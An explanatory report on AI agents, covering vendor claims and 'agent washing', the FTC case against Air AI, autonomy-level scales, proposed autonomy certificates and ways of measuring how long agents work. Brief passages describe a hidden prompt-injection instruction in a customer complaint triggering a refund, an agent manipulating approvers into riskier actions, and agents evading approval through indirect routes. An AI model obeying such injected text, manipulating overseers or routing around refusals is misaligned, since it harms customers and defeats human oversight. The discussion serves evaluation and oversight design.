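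Even Gartner's forecasts are hard to compare with each other. In June 2025 it predicted that 33% of business software applications would include "agentic AI" by 2028. In August, Gartner (2025) predicted that up to 40% would include "task-specific agents" by 2026. Either Gartner had become far more optimistic over the summer, or the two phrases cover different products. In the August forecast, Gartner said an assistant becomes an agent when it is specialized and can perform complex tasks from end to end, such as scanning a network for threats and starting a response.

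The most recent warning came in May 2026, when Gartner (2026) said that agent washing was creating risks for buyers of supply-chain planning software, which companies use to decide what to make, order and ship. According to Gartner, most of the "agentic" features on sale interpreted questions, made recommendations or held conversations, and did not fundamentally change how decisions were made. Autonomous planning would require software to generate plans, choose the best one and carry it out without human intervention. Gartner judged that any vendor claiming to do all this before 2027 was overstating what was possible.

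A product can fall short of this high standard and still be an agent. The ordering agent waits for a manager's approval, so it isn't autonomous in Gartner's sense, but a model still chooses its steps. Gartner recommends current agents for frequent planning jobs of medium complexity where mistakes do little harm, such as adjusting the settings for automatic restocking. A seller that accurately describes such a product as an agent isn't agent washing, but one that calls it "autonomous planning" is exaggerating.

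### What happens when a buyer asks for "agentic capabilities"

Suppose a retailer asks suppliers for software with "agentic capabilities" to handle returned goods. One supplier offers a chatbot that explains the returns policy. Another offers a workflow that refunds any item returned within 30 days and sends the rest to an employee. A third offers an agent that reads the customer's complaint, checks the delivery records, decides how much to refund and pays it. Each supplier can claim to meet the request under some company's definition, or at least some company's use, of "agentic".

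CSIS makes this argument about military purchasing. If buyers ask for "agentic capabilities" without specifying what the system must do, suppliers can nominally meet the requirement with very different systems. The buyer may end up with what CSIS calls "glorified chatbots", or with more autonomy than anyone realised. Unexpected autonomy is more dangerous than wasting money on a chatbot, because a retailer that doesn't realise it has bought an agent may not have set a limit on refunds. CSIS adds that underselling can be as misleading as overselling, since a supplier can avoid scrutiny by marketing a powerful system as a simple assistant.

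CSIS also expects the confusion to undermine testing. A test suited to a script reveals little about a system that chooses its own actions, and evaluators who don't know which one they have may choose the wrong test. This is plausible, but much of it is prediction, since CSIS explains how a purchase could go wrong without documenting one that did. It also quotes a survey in which 35% of organisations had begun to use agentic AI. The same confusion makes that figure hard to interpret, because the respondents may have had anything from a chatbot to the research system in mind.

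### The case against Air AI

Regulators can act against false claims about a product without deciding what an agent is. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked a federal court to stop Air AI from making allegedly deceptive claims. Air AI sold business coaching, support services and licences to resell its services. Its main attraction was "conversational AI" that could supposedly replace human customer service staff. According to the FTC (2025), some customers lost as much as $250,000.

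According to the FTC's complaint, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Air AI advertised a tool, sometimes called Odin, as a way to replace sales representatives with AI agents. The company promised "infinite memory, perfect recall" and the ability to "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications". The FTC accused it of misrepresenting the performance and central characteristics of its services, among other things.

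Most of the allegations, however, were about money. The FTC alleged that Air AI told customers they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and that it guaranteed refunds it rarely paid. The FTC would have a much harder case against a company that sold an ordinary chatbot as an agent but promised no profits and honoured its refunds.

Air AI and its operators settled with the FTC in March 2026. The proposed order, which needed a judge's signature to take effect, would impose an $18 million judgment but suspend most of it because they could not pay. They would hand over $50,000, a fifth of what the FTC said a single customer could lose. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities, making earnings claims without adequate evidence, and misrepresenting goods and services.

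A settlement of this kind does not establish whether Odin could do what the advertisements promised, and it sets no legal standard for the word "agent". It does suggest that claims an investigator can test are worth getting in writing, such as a claim that software takes actions in 5,000 applications. A claim that software is "an agent" is harder to test because the seller can choose among several definitions.

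### The sellers' reply

Sellers can fairly respond that buyers want their problems solved and don't particularly need autonomy. The companies that build the models often take a similar view. Anthropic recommends the simplest solution that works. OpenAI suggests reserving agents for jobs that involve difficult judgements, unwieldy sets of rules or a lot of unstructured text, and says that otherwise a "deterministic solution", one that follows fixed rules, may be enough. Even Gartner recommends agents for decisions, ordinary automation for routine work and assistants for simple retrieval.

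The retailer in the example may well prefer the workflow. If nearly all its returns are straightforward, a fixed rule will handle them cheaply and treat every customer alike. Anthropic notes that some suppliers of customer support software charge only for the cases their product resolves, and a retailer paying on those terms has less reason to care how the software reached the answer. Microsoft's defenders could also argue that using "agent" broadly helps ordinary office workers find useful features, and that giving a meeting summariser an inflated title harms nobody.

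This is a good argument for the products but a weak one for calling them agents. If a workflow is the best tool for a job, its supplier can sell it as a workflow and explain the advantage. The label also affects other decisions. A security team needs to know whether a model will choose which records to open, and a manager deciding how many staff to keep needs to know how many cases will still require a person. Neither can learn this from paying per resolved case, which could also reward a supplier whose system gives refunds too readily.

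Using the word "agent" loosely isn't dishonest in itself. Microsoft states that its agents include simple ones that respond to prompts, so a customer who reads the description can find out what the product is. The serious complaint is against sellers who call a product an agent without describing what it does.

### What a buyer needs to know

The retailer can learn most by finding out whether a product follows preset steps or chooses its own. It can test this by giving each product a case that its designer probably didn't plan for, such as an order that arrived in two parcels, one of them damaged. A workflow will apply whichever rule fits, or pass the case to an employee. An agent may look up both deliveries and ask the customer for a photograph. A rehearsed demonstration won't reveal the difference, because a good workflow looks the same as a good agent when everything goes to plan.

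The retailer also needs a list of everything the product can read or change. OpenAI advises developers to rate the risk of each tool by whether it can alter data, whether the action is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A supplier that has done this can show customers the ratings. Access also matters for security, because a customer could write a complaint that contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. An agent with access to payments could follow the instruction and send the money, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. Anthropic says there is no rigorous standard test for comparing agents' resistance to such attacks, so the retailer would have to ask how the supplier tested its product and then try some attacks itself.

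"Human oversight" could mean that an employee approves every refund, approves only those above £100, or reads a summary at the end of the week. A retailer should know which of these applies, who can change the setting, and what makes the software start and stop.

Claims about memory and learning are especially easy to misread because a product can "learn" in several ways. Google Cloud and Duraipandian both describe agents as learning from experience, but this could mean that the supplier retrains the model, the scaffold saves notes about each customer, or an employee updates the instructions by hand. The retailer can test whether a correction lasts by correcting a mistake on Monday and presenting a similar case in a new session on Friday.

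The number of agents in a product is not worth asking about. Boris Mann, whom Willison quotes, compares "11 AI agents" to 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs. The retailer would learn more by testing the product on its own past cases and measuring the share handled correctly without help, the cost per case, and the number of wrong refunds. The contract should specify who pays for those refunds.

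## Levels of autonomy

Researchers have tried to sort the many arrangements that suppliers call "human oversight" into levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without involving the user. This differs from capability, which is how well the system does its task, whether or not anyone supervises it.

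A system can be highly autonomous without being very capable. A small model that sorts a company's email all night with nobody checking is one example, even if it makes many mistakes. A model capable of rebuilding a payment system by itself has little autonomy if it has to ask before each change. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which in practice depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unsupervised all day.

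Autonomy scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea machines. Recent schemes grade AI agents by the user's role, by how much work the system can do alone, or by the code that runs it.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by what its user does:

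| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the user gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The user, with the agent doing small tasks on request | Throughout; the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Often; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3. Consultant | Mostly the agent | Mostly the agent | When the agent wants expertise or a preference |
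| 4. Approver | The agent | The agent | When the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval |
| 5. Observer | The agent | The agent | Never, except to read the logs or switch the agent off |

They illustrate the levels with a single request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level. At level 1, the user decides to start with a web search, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, perhaps assigning the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. At level 3, the user can ask for a different plan but can't edit it directly, and the agent later asks which areas of the literature to explore further. At level 4, the agent shows its plan for information only and interrupts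 the user when, for example, a database requires a login. At level 5, it works around such obstacles and delivers a finished report.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent asks questions at both. Before writing a report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it. A level 4 agent would choose a format, such as bullet points, and ask the user to confirm it.

The role names can also be misleading. Lassiter and Bent compare them with Google DeepMind's levels, which name the AI's role instead of the user's, so "consultant" and "collaborator" come in the opposite order. Feng and colleagues use "user" to mean whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent, so a level 4 agent could get all its approvals without a person involved.

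*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 products. It placed chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Business agents were often at level 1 or 2 while an employee was setting them up, but at levels 3 to 5 once an event such as a new email could start them. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to 4. These ratings are based on public documentation and demonstrations, not experimental tests of the agents. They still show that a product often has no single level, because its autonomy depends on the feature in use and the user's settings.

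### Levels borrowed from cars

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel based their autonomy scale on the levels of driving automation set by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE):

| Level | Car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | The system acts only as a person dictates |
| 1 | One automated function assists the driver | It does a single task automatically, and a person directly oversees the rest |
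| 2 | Several functions work together, but the driver stays engaged | It does a range of tasks, but a person stays engaged and ready to take over |
| 3 | The car does all the driving in some conditions, with the driver ready to take over | It does most tasks alone but needs a person's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | The car needs no driver in specific conditions | It does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it outside them |
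| 5 | The car needs no driver in any conditions | It does all tasks without oversight or control |

*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents that manage and analyse data need levels of autonomy like those for cars. "Self-driving" used to cover everything from driver assistance to nearly full automation, much as "agent" now covers very different products. The SAE levels gave manufacturers, regulators and insurers a common language and made clear when the driver was responsible and when the car was. The survey wants similar clarity for data agents, since it may be unclear whether the operator or the vendor is liable if one leaks records. It proposes six levels, also modelled on the SAE's.

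The analogy with driving has limits. Driving is one activity, and engineers can list the conditions in which a car may do it alone, such as certain roads or weather. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks a general-purpose agent might do, so it is hard to tell whether it does "most" of them alone. If an agent handles 95 of 100 steps, the five left to a person may or may not be the important ones. A car company may well aim for level 5, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider it undesirable for AI agents unless the system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and its behaviour is reliably aligned with what people want.

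Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, make a more basic complaint in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They argue that scales based on driving often combine what a system can do with what its owner allows. On Zhu and colleagues' scale, for example, human supervision ends at level 4, and level 5 adds a capability, the ability to invent new methods. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has a milder version of the problem, because they define autonomy as a capacity and describe most levels by what the system "can" do.

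### Scoring the code

Both of these schemes require someone to judge how an agent behaves. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, instead read the code of the scaffold, without running the agent. They grade five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy. The first two concern the agent's possible impact and the other three concern oversight:

- **Actions:** the agent can only converse, can use specific tools, or can run any code it writes.
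- **Environment:** the agent has restricted access to the internet and computing power, runs in a container that protects the host computer, or has access to both the internet and the host.
- **Orchestration:** the steps are fixed, flexible but limited in number, or unlimited.
- **Human in the loop:** the agent always consults the user, consults the user about when to stop, or never does.
- **Observability:** the user gets a dashboard or explanations, the system only keeps logs, or it keeps none.

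Cihon and colleagues tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Several of the attributes each correspond to a single setting, such as "human_input_mode", which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers graded each application and then agreed on a result. Eight of the ten got the higher grade for actions, seven for environment and seven for having no human in the loop. Only three had no limit on their steps.

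The researchers measured their initial agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

*κ* = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The overall score was 0.64, which is respectable, but the scores for individual attributes ranged from 0.67 for orchestration to 0.30 for actions. The graders therefore agreed least about what an agent could do, which is probably what a safety inspector would most want to know. One reason is that developers add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, so the standard settings don't reveal everything. The paper is also inconsistent about observability. Its table gives five applications the lower grade, while its text says that none received it.

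Inspectors can read code cheaply and safely before anyone uses the agent. Doing so also showed that most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who choose the defaults affect how much oversight many agents get. But code doesn't show how the model behaves or whether the user pays attention. It can also give a false impression of oversight, because one agent in an application may talk to the user while several others work without consulting anyone.

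### One coding agent on three scales

The table applies the three schemes to the coding agent from the six test systems, both as it is and in an automatic mode in which it no longer asks before each edit or command:

| Scheme | Asks before acting | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1 or level 4 | Level 3 or 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Level 2 as set up, level 3 by ability | Level 3 |
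| Cihon and colleagues: actions | Higher | Higher |
| Environment, on the user's own computer | Higher | Higher |
| Orchestration, with a limit on steps | Middle | Middle |
| Human in the loop | Lower | Higher |
| Observability, with each action on screen | Lower | Lower |

The cautious mode is the hardest to place in Feng and colleagues' scheme. They list approval before actions as one of the controls for level 1, but a level 1 user also does the planning, whereas this agent decides for itself which files to read and what to change. The mode fits level 4 well, because a level 4 user can specify in advance which actions need approval, and this user has specified all of them. The scale is based on the assumption that an agent which does more of the planning will also need less approval, which is often true but not in this mode. In automatic mode, the agent is at level 3 if it still asks about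 the user's preferences and at level 4 if it only asks for help when stuck. It isn't at level 5, because the user can still step in.

The agent's level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale depends on whether one grades its setup or its ability. The earlier rating of 2 describes the setup. But the same software can do most of the job alone once the user changes the mode, which suggests level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3 because it could carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision.

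Only one of Cihon and colleagues' five grades changes with the mode. Their profile shows that the agent can run any command on the user's computer in both modes, and that the user's approval is the main safeguard in the cautious mode. This is more useful to a security team than a single number, although the low agreement about actions is a reason to check that grade carefully.

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. Staufer and colleagues treat level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as equivalent to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A contract that specifies "level 3 autonomy" should therefore name the scale.

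### Can a developer simply choose the level?

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from capability. They say a developer can make an agent consult the user more or less often without changing its model or tools.

This is clearly true when the developer wants less autonomy than the agent could handle. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil restricted in this way. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They judged it capable of working alone, but a person approves its consequential actions because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out some tasks under supervision, but ExxonMobil only lets it give advice, because its conclusions are hard to check and a wrongly sized piece of equipment is hard to replace once it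 is down a well. The company's own employees did the assessments and don't report whether the restrictions prevented any accidents.

Zheng and colleagues treat a system's capability as an upper limit on its autonomy, so a system that can reason but not plan can be allowed to give advice but not to run a workflow. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) argue that a limit is needed because a person who is less involved can correct fewer mistakes. Either the agent has to be reliable enough to work without those corrections, or its developer has to restrict what it can affect. They consider an agent that reads new legislation all day and posts summaries suitable for high autonomy, because it can't change any official record. An agent that files contracts by itself is much riskier. Safin and Balta sketch this trade-off as a set of curves but do not measure it.

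Feng and colleagues can accept most of this. They acknowledge that capability influences autonomy, but point out that a fairly weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. A developer can also leave a weak agent alone with a difficult task, and the agent then has high autonomy even if the result is useless.

Their thesis is harder to defend for the middle levels, where the agent has to recognise when to consult someone. Safin and Balta distinguish a *checkpoint*, a pause that always happens at a fixed step, from an *escalation*, a pause the agent initiates when it judges that it shouldn't continue alone. A developer can add a checkpoint to any agent, however weak, but escalation only works if the agent is capable of recognising that it is uncertain or that an action is serious. Anthropic says there is no rigorous standard test of how reliably agents do this. An agent designed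 for level 3 may therefore behave like a level 5 agent whenever it is confidently wrong.

### When approval is only nominal

Human approval can also fail as a check. A manager who can't read code can approve every edit the coding agent proposes, and so can an expert who has stopped reading them. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4. They add that an agent with goals contrary to its user's could exploit it by gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions.

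A simple calculation illustrates how much the approver matters. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, each with an independent 1% chance of being harmful, and the approver catches a share *q* of the harmful ones. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − *q*))¹⁰⁰.

This is about 63% if the approver catches nothing (*q* = 0) and about 10% if the approver catches 90%, but both arrangements have the same level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale. The figure would also be about 10% for an agent ten times as reliable with an approver who catches nothing. The level is therefore a poor guide to the risk without some knowledge of how capable the agent and the approver are.

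*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, sets conditions that a human operator has to meet and argues that one who can't meet them "should not be counted" as oversight. On that view, an agent with an inattentive approver is operating alone.

Supporters of the thesis can reply that bad oversight is partly a result of bad design. Claude Code's Plan Mode, for example, lets the user review and edit the whole plan before work starts, instead of approving dozens of small steps. Good oversight also doesn't require constant approval. Anthropic argues that it depends on being able to intervene, and reports that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Feng and colleagues suggest that the user's involvement could even make the result worse in some very complex work.

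These replies support a narrower version of the thesis. A developer can decide when an agent must stop and ask a question, but can't ensure that the person answering understands it. According to Anthropic, three things shape autonomy: the model, the user and the product. Of these, the developer usually has the least control over the user.

### Autonomy certificates

A customer can't easily check a developer's claim that an agent will always ask first. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates*, each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government body, a nonprofit or a company. A developer would submit a working agent together with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests.

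A certificate would apply only to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool that could alter a database, the certificate would need renewing, because the agent might now face decisions that the issuer never tested. Certificates could also help engineers combine agents from different companies, since a team of only level 1 agents, for instance, would just wait for instructions.

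Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*. The tester sets a required success rate, *T*, and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches *T*, it is at level 5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who can give approvals, then with one who can also give advice, and so on. The agent's level is the highest one at which it reaches *T*.

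Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 80% with approvals and 95% with advice. It is at level 5 if *T* is 50%, level 4 if *T* is 75%, and level 3 if *T* is 90%. The agent's design is the same in all three cases, so the test measures how much help the agent needs to reach *T*. That is largely a measure of capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate from autonomy. A strong coding agent that always asks permission could be rated level 5 if it passes the tasks when the tester lets it run alone.

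The test would help a developer decide how much autonomy an agent can handle. A certificate needs different evidence, namely that the agent stops when it is supposed to, even if it could finish the job without asking. For a level 4 coding agent, an issuer would have to check at least these things:

- The agent requests approval for every action on the agreed list, including when it reaches the same result by an unusual route, such as writing a script that deletes files instead of deleting them directly.
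- It recognises serious actions that nobody thought to put on the list.
- It accepts a refusal and doesn't look for a way around it.
- The scaffold blocks unapproved actions even if the model attempts them.
- Typical approvers notice harmful changes that the issuer has deliberately inserted.

Private tests of the agent could cover the first four, though no finite set of tests can prove that an agent will always stop. The last requires studying people, and the result might not hold for a customer whose staff are busier or less expert. Feng and colleagues' proposal includes tests of how the agent and user interact, but no minimum standard for the approver.

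Even an accurate certificate would not measure danger directly. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that can do so only after a user clicks to approve. They conclude that the two pose similar risks if that click is the only difference between them.

Companies may also treat a high level as an achievement. Accenture's *Certifying Agents* describes a certification scheme with very similar user roles but calls the levels "capability maturity", and Accenture's *Agent Maturity* page ranks level 5 as the most mature. A supplier whose capable agent asks for permission would have a reason to remove the approvals to get a better rating, even if they made its customers safer.

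## Four ways to measure how long an agent works

A level of autonomy doesn't include a duration. A level 4 agent might work for thirty seconds before it needs a password, or it might work for a month. When a company claims that its agent "works for days", it could mean any of four quantities:

- **Task length** is the time a skilled person would need for the task.
- **Running time** is the time the system itself spends working.
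- **Unattended time** is the time between one human intervention and the next.
- **Elapsed time** is the calendar time from the request to the outcome, including any waiting.

If a single agent does the job, its running time and its unattended time can't exceed the elapsed time, because both are parts of it. Task length can exceed the elapsed time. If an agent spent an hour on a database migration that would take an engineer a week, only the task length would be a week.

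### One order for parts

Prakash's *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* gives a timetable for one of the six test systems, an agent that orders parts. When a part runs low, the agent gets quotes, chooses a supplier and asks the procurement manager to approve the price. Approval takes two days. The agent then places the order and tracks it until the parts arrive three weeks later.

Prakash gives the length of both waits, but not how long the agent is active or how long a human buyer would need. The table fills those gaps with assumptions:

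| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | 3 hours | Assumed: a buyer's time for comparing quotes, ordering and chasing the supplier |
| Running time | 15 minutes | Assumed: all the agent's short bursts of activity added together |
| Unattended time | Up to 21 days | The wait for delivery, assuming that nobody at the manufacturer steps in |
| Elapsed time | At least 23 days | Two days for approval and 21 for delivery, plus however long the quotes take |

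On these figures, the agent is active less than 0.05% of the time. It "works for weeks" in elapsed time and perhaps in unattended time, but it is active for only a quarter of an hour, in which it does work that would take a person a few hours. If the manager also had to approve a progress report every morning, the unattended time would fall to about a day, and only the elapsed time would still be weeks. Prakash avoids this confusion by explaining in a footnote that "long horizon" does not refer to how long an agent can work without interruption.

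### How each figure can mislead

Running time makes a slow system look impressive. An agent that repeats the same failing command all night has a long running time, and a faster model has a shorter running time than a slower one for the same work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an optional fast mode makes the models generate text up to 2.5 times as quickly, so ten hours of text generation could take as little as four hours. Running time also doesn't reflect how many agents are working. Ten agents testing different parts of a program at the same time do ten agent-hours of work in one hour.

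Unattended time depends on people as much as on the system. If a programmer starts a coding agent at eleven at night and goes to bed for eight hours, the agent is unattended for eight hours, whether it needed no help or needed help at midnight and carried on without it.

Elapsed time depends on everyone else involved. If the supplier delivers two weeks late, the order takes 37 days instead of 23, although the agent may have done nothing extra except send a reminder. Task length avoids these problems because it describes the job rather than the run, but that also means a manager can't use it to work out when the work will be ready or how often somebody will have to check it.

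### From 30 hours to "days at a time"

Companies usually base their claims about endurance on running time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, from September 2025, reported that the model had stayed focused for more than 30 hours on complex tasks. Fortune (2025) added that Opus 4, released four months earlier, could run for only seven hours, and that Sonnet 4.5 had built an entire application "with minimal oversight". That phrase could mean that an engineer stepped in only once or as often as every hour.

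Two months later, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) claimed the model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. OpenAI said the model would keep fixing failures and "ultimately deliver a successful result". It didn't say how many tasks ran that long, how many succeeded or whether anyone stepped in. The Decoder, a news site, also noted the lack of detail about the workloads. OpenAI still advised developers to review the agent's work before using it.

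By 2026, the claimed working time had grown to days. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable* says that Fable 5 can "work for days at a time" inside a scaffold such as Claude Code, delegating to other agents and checking its own work. The page again promises "minimal oversight" for business tasks, but it describes the results as ready for the customer to review, so a person is still expected to check them.

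OpenAI's claims are more modest for office work. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), OpenAI says ChatGPT Work can stay with a project "for hours if needed". Ars Technica had complained that tasks in an earlier OpenAI product tended to stop after a few minutes. OpenAI also announced that it would buy Ona, whose technology lets agents continue after a user's session ends. In that announcement, it wrote that the most valuable work in Codex was unfolding "over hours or days". OpenAI also wants people to be able to check progress, give direction and make decisions along the way, so the agents would not necessarily work unsupervised for days.

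Google uses "days" in yet another sense. Osmani reports that Google sells a service for agents that "run autonomously for days at a time", with the example of a week-long sequence of messages to potential customers. The agent presumably spends most of that week waiting for replies, as with the ordering agent.

The longest current claim is that Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system in eight days (192 hours) without a break, coordinating more than 1,000 other agents. 余 (2026) reports this in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*, an article for the Chinese technology site Huxiu. A thousand agents working throughout would have put in 192,000 agent-hours, but each may have lasted only a few minutes. 余 doesn't report how many ran at once or what the engineers were doing in the meantime.

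A running time is hard to interpret without knowing how much work the agent did in it. In 2025, Anthropic cited a 30-hour run as evidence that an agent could keep working for a long time. When it announced Fable 5.2, it reported that the new models had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check it. In that case, the 30 hours was evidence of how fast the models worked.

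### How long people leave Claude Code alone

Most use is very different from these demonstrations. In a February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic timed each turn in interactive Claude Code sessions, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. This measures how long the agent runs in a single unattended stretch. The ordering agent would probably score only a few minutes, because its turn would end when it asked the manager for approval.

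The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the beginning of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

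The median is slightly misleading because it gives every turn equal weight, however long it lasts. One 45-minute turn takes as long as 60 turns of 45 seconds, so rare long turns could still make up a substantial part of the agent's work. But even the 99.9th percentile was under an hour, although Anthropic and OpenAI had by then both claimed runs of a day or more.

The rise was also smooth across several model releases. If better models were the only cause, the figure should have jumped with each release. Anthropic infers that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product also contributed.

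In the same study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by the time they had completed 750. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns for new users to about 9% for experienced ones, perhaps partly because experienced users attempted harder tasks. The approval figures are probably out of date, because automatic mode was not yet Claude Code's usual starting point.

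The agent also limited how long it worked unattended by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments and may have asked some unnecessary questions.

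The study also covers only one company's models, and its data on durations come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. Programmers can test code before they release it, so they can leave an agent alone more easily than people in law or medicine could. Claude itself classified the complexity of the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check its classifications.

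### Why 42 minutes is not a seventh of five hours

Anthropic compares its results with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person that long. Anthropic gives the 99.9th percentile turn in this comparison as about 42 minutes. That is how long the agent worked, whereas the time horizon is based on how long a person would take, so the comparison doesn't show that users let the agent use only a seventh of its ability.

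But METR's five hours is how long the task would take a human, while Anthropic's 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent that does five hours of human work in 42 minutes would produce both figures, even if it had no unused ability. METR's tests also have no users to interrupt the agent and no real consequences if it fails. A manager might reasonably refuse to leave an agent alone with a task it has only a 50% chance of completing.

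Anthropic acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable, but concludes that together they suggest people give models less freedom than the models can handle. That may well be true, but the better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, staff at an AI company are unusually expert users, and Anthropic used Claude to judge which sessions had succeeded.

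### Newer usage data

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used Claude Code data from the spring of 2026 and found a median turn of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The 94 minutes is about double the January figure, but the two are not directly comparable. Jellyfish counts the time from one human input to the next, including idle time, and adds a minute to every turn. The users also differ, because the data come from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams.

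Some of the longest turns were mostly waiting. In a small sample, Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another resumed every ten minutes to check something and produced no output.

Jellyfish also reports that 83% of turns in the longest 0.1% had low supervision, meaning a person was active at most 30% of the time. This partly follows from the definitions, because a turn can only become long if nobody types. A programmer who watches the screen for an hour without typing counts as absent.

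Jellyfish Research found that a turn in the longest 0.1% produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as a turn in the shortest 90%. It concludes that long-running agents are more productive, but the long turns produced fewer commits per minute, because they lasted at least an hour and a half and the typical turn lasted a minute. Jellyfish also confuses task length with running time when it takes METR's trend as a forecast of how long agents will be able to run.

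Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured activity instead of time. It covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction from the user set off about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

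An instruction from a user Claude rated as a novice at the task typically led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Unlike elapsed time, an action count doesn't rise when the model is slow or a test takes an hour, but an agent can still inflate it by repeating itself.

Both of Anthropic's studies measure interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. The June study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Agents that start on a timer or run overnight probably fall into that excluded group, so the studies can't show how common multi-day runs are.

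### Surviving a restart

If an agent crashes during a one-minute job, the user can start the job again. Restarting a three-week order could mean buying the parts twice. A long job therefore needs *saved state*, a record of its progress kept outside the running program. Osmani describes an agent that spends four hours processing 200 documents and hits an error on the next one. Without saved state, it has to start again from the first document.

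*Durable execution* is a more systematic form of saved state. The software that runs the agent's program records the result of each step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program starts again from the top, but for each completed step it receives the recorded result instead of repeating the action. Applied to the order for parts, it works like this:

1. The agent asks suppliers for quotes, and the software records their replies.
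2. The model chooses a supplier, and the software records the choice.
3. The manager approves the price, and the software records the approval.
4. The agent places the order, and the software records the supplier's confirmation.
5. During the second week of waiting, the server crashes.
6. The program restarts. It takes the results of the first four steps from the record, without contacting anyone, and goes back to waiting for the delivery.

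Morling built a small system of this kind and demonstrates it with a program that adds the numbers from 0 to 4 in five steps. If the program fails at the third step, the next run takes the first two results from the record and still produces the correct total of 10.

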